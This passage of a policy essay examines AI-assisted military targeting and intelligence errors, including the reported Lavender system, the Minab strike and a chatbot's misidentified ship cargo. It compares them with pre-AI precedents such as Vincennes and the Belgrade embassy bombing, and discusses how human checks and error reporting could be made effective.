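Keating also cites reports that Israel used a system called Lavender in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas. Sources told the Israeli magazine +972 that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" for its output, although it made errors in about 10% of cases. Some said they spent around 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-checking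 intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If +972's sources are right, command policy mattered more than the design of the screen. They said commanders had approved wide use of the system after checking a sample of its results, and had allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians. The army disputed this account too. Under such rules, a clearer display would probably change little, because the organisation already knew the system's error rate and had accepted it. Longer reviews, a lower limit on civilian deaths or a requirement for a second source would probably do more. Because the basic facts are disputed, Lavender is weaker evidence about how people use AI than the investigated cases are.

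### Intelligence failures before AI

The main reply to the 2026 cases is that governments made the same mistakes without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies crisis games at Stanford, told Keating that "before AI, we always had bad intel officers". Such officers don't ask where their data came from or brief colleagues on the uncertainty.

There are close precedents for both cases. In 1993, American intelligence claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces shadowed the ship for weeks until it docked in Saudi Arabia, where inspectors found none of the chemicals. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after the CIA had used poor maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency. Reviewers did not catch the mistake because their databases still listed the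 embassy at an address it had left three years earlier. One intelligence officer doubted the target and made calls about it, but the strike went ahead.

The precedents are a good argument against treating Minab as a new kind of failure. Belgrade involved old data, databases that repeated each other, and a doubt that didn't reach the commander. The precedents also give reason to expect some benefit from AI, since software could search many databases for conflicting addresses more thoroughly than a tired reviewer could.

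But AI can make a familiar mistake more common or more dangerous. Schneider worries that AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. A poor analyst with a chatbot can also write more reports, and a planner with faster targeting software can use more old entries in a day. If one entry in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, a staff that strikes 100 targets a day will act on such an entry about once every ten days. At 1,000 targets a day, it will act on about one every day with the same data. AI would have to reduce the error rate tenfold just to keep the number of mistakes the same.

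AI might do that in some jobs, but nobody outside the armed forces can tell, because the military has not published error rates for AI-assisted and ordinary reports. The Chinese ship incident shows that AI can introduce a serious error into a crisis, but not that analysts who use AI make more errors than those who don't.

### What made a check effective

People were present in all of these cases and formally approved the action in most of them. The table compares the evidence that could have corrected each error.

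| Case | Main error | Evidence against it | Time to decide | What happened to that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Crew reported a descending fighter | Aegis data and another ship's assessment | Under four minutes | It did not reach the captain in usable form |
| Patriot and the Tornado | System classified a jet as a missile | Wider air picture and the jet's later path | About one minute | The crew lacked the first and fired before the second |
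| Gettysburg | Crew took a jet for a missile | Calls to cease fire | Probably very short | People ignored or did not hear them |
| Minab (reported) | Database listed a school as a naval site | Satellite images and an analyst's note | Years to correct the data | The note stayed in a separate tool |
| Chinese ship (reported) | Chatbot misidentified the cargo | The intelligence behind the report | Unclear | Officials examined it before boarding |

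Time mattered less than it might seem. The Patriot crew had almost no time to decide, but the error in Minab went uncorrected for years. In both cases, the people who approved the strike lacked information that existed elsewhere. More time would have helped them only if the information on their screens had changed, as the board of inquiry thought it would have for the Tornado.

In the Chinese ship case, the check worked because officials went back to the original intelligence, instead of rereading the finished report, while the forces could still turn back. Staff did much the same during the American nuclear false alarms when they called the radar sites. On the Gettysburg, by contrast, somebody recognised the danger but could not get the firing stopped. An effective check therefore needs both good evidence and a way to reach the person who can halt the action.

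Officials may also have looked again at the ship because boarding a Chinese vessel is unusual and obviously politically dangerous. One building among 1,000 targets attracts much less attention. This is a guess, since nobody has publicly explained why they looked again. Luck is also a possible explanation, since only one of these cases was a success.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes a British practice that would make such questions more routine. A legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser separately considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike might still divide an alliance or turn a useful local community hostile. Asking someone whether boarding a Chinese ship is wise should lead staff to demand more evidence, even if no one suspects a software error.

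But two advisers who read the same false report will start from the same error. The policy adviser can ask how bad a mistake would be, but someone else still has to check the original evidence. That person should preferably not be the analyst who wrote the report, because the laboratory studies suggest that people who share a display are poor backups for each other. For a planned operation, this check might take an hour or so and seems well worth the time.

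A Patriot crew may have only a minute before a missile arrives, so most of the useful human judgement has to come earlier, when commanders decide what the system may classify as a threat, which identification codes it needs and when it may fire automatically. They can also require the system to stop relying on a sensor that has failed. Summers similarly wants allied governments to agree which judgements should remain human before they fully integrate these systems. Asking a person for final approval is a poor substitute for these decisions, although that person may still catch a few obvious errors.

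### The successes that nobody reports

These cases are a badly skewed sample because failures are more likely to be reported than successes. A missile that hits an airliner prompts an official inquiry, but nobody investigates when software helps a crew to recognise an airliner and hold fire. Correct intelligence reports rarely make the news either, so newspaper readers will hear about the chatbot that got one cargo wrong without learning how often chatbots get them right.

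Failures caused by too much caution can be just as deadly and should be counted too. In May 1987, fourteen months before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the American frigate USS Stark failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft, whose two missiles killed 37 sailors. Captains in the Gulf knew about the Stark. A rule requiring every crew to wait longer before firing would have saved the airliner, but it might also have led to the loss of a ship.

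Armed forces can hide failures as well as successes, particularly when the victims are far away or when somebody stops an operation before anyone gets hurt. The incident with the Chinese ship became public only because people talked to CNN, and there may have been other near misses that nobody talked about. For Minab, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted early on that Maven's exact role in the war was unclear. Outsiders therefore can't assume that the true record is better than the public one.

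Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots and air-traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, in exchange for some protection from punishment. The armed forces could set up a similar system for AI-assisted reports and targets, with classified details where necessary. Voluntary reports wouldn't give an error rate, because people choose what to send in. Measuring that rate would require random audits like those proposed for Maven, and the audits should also cover cases where a crew correctly did nothing.
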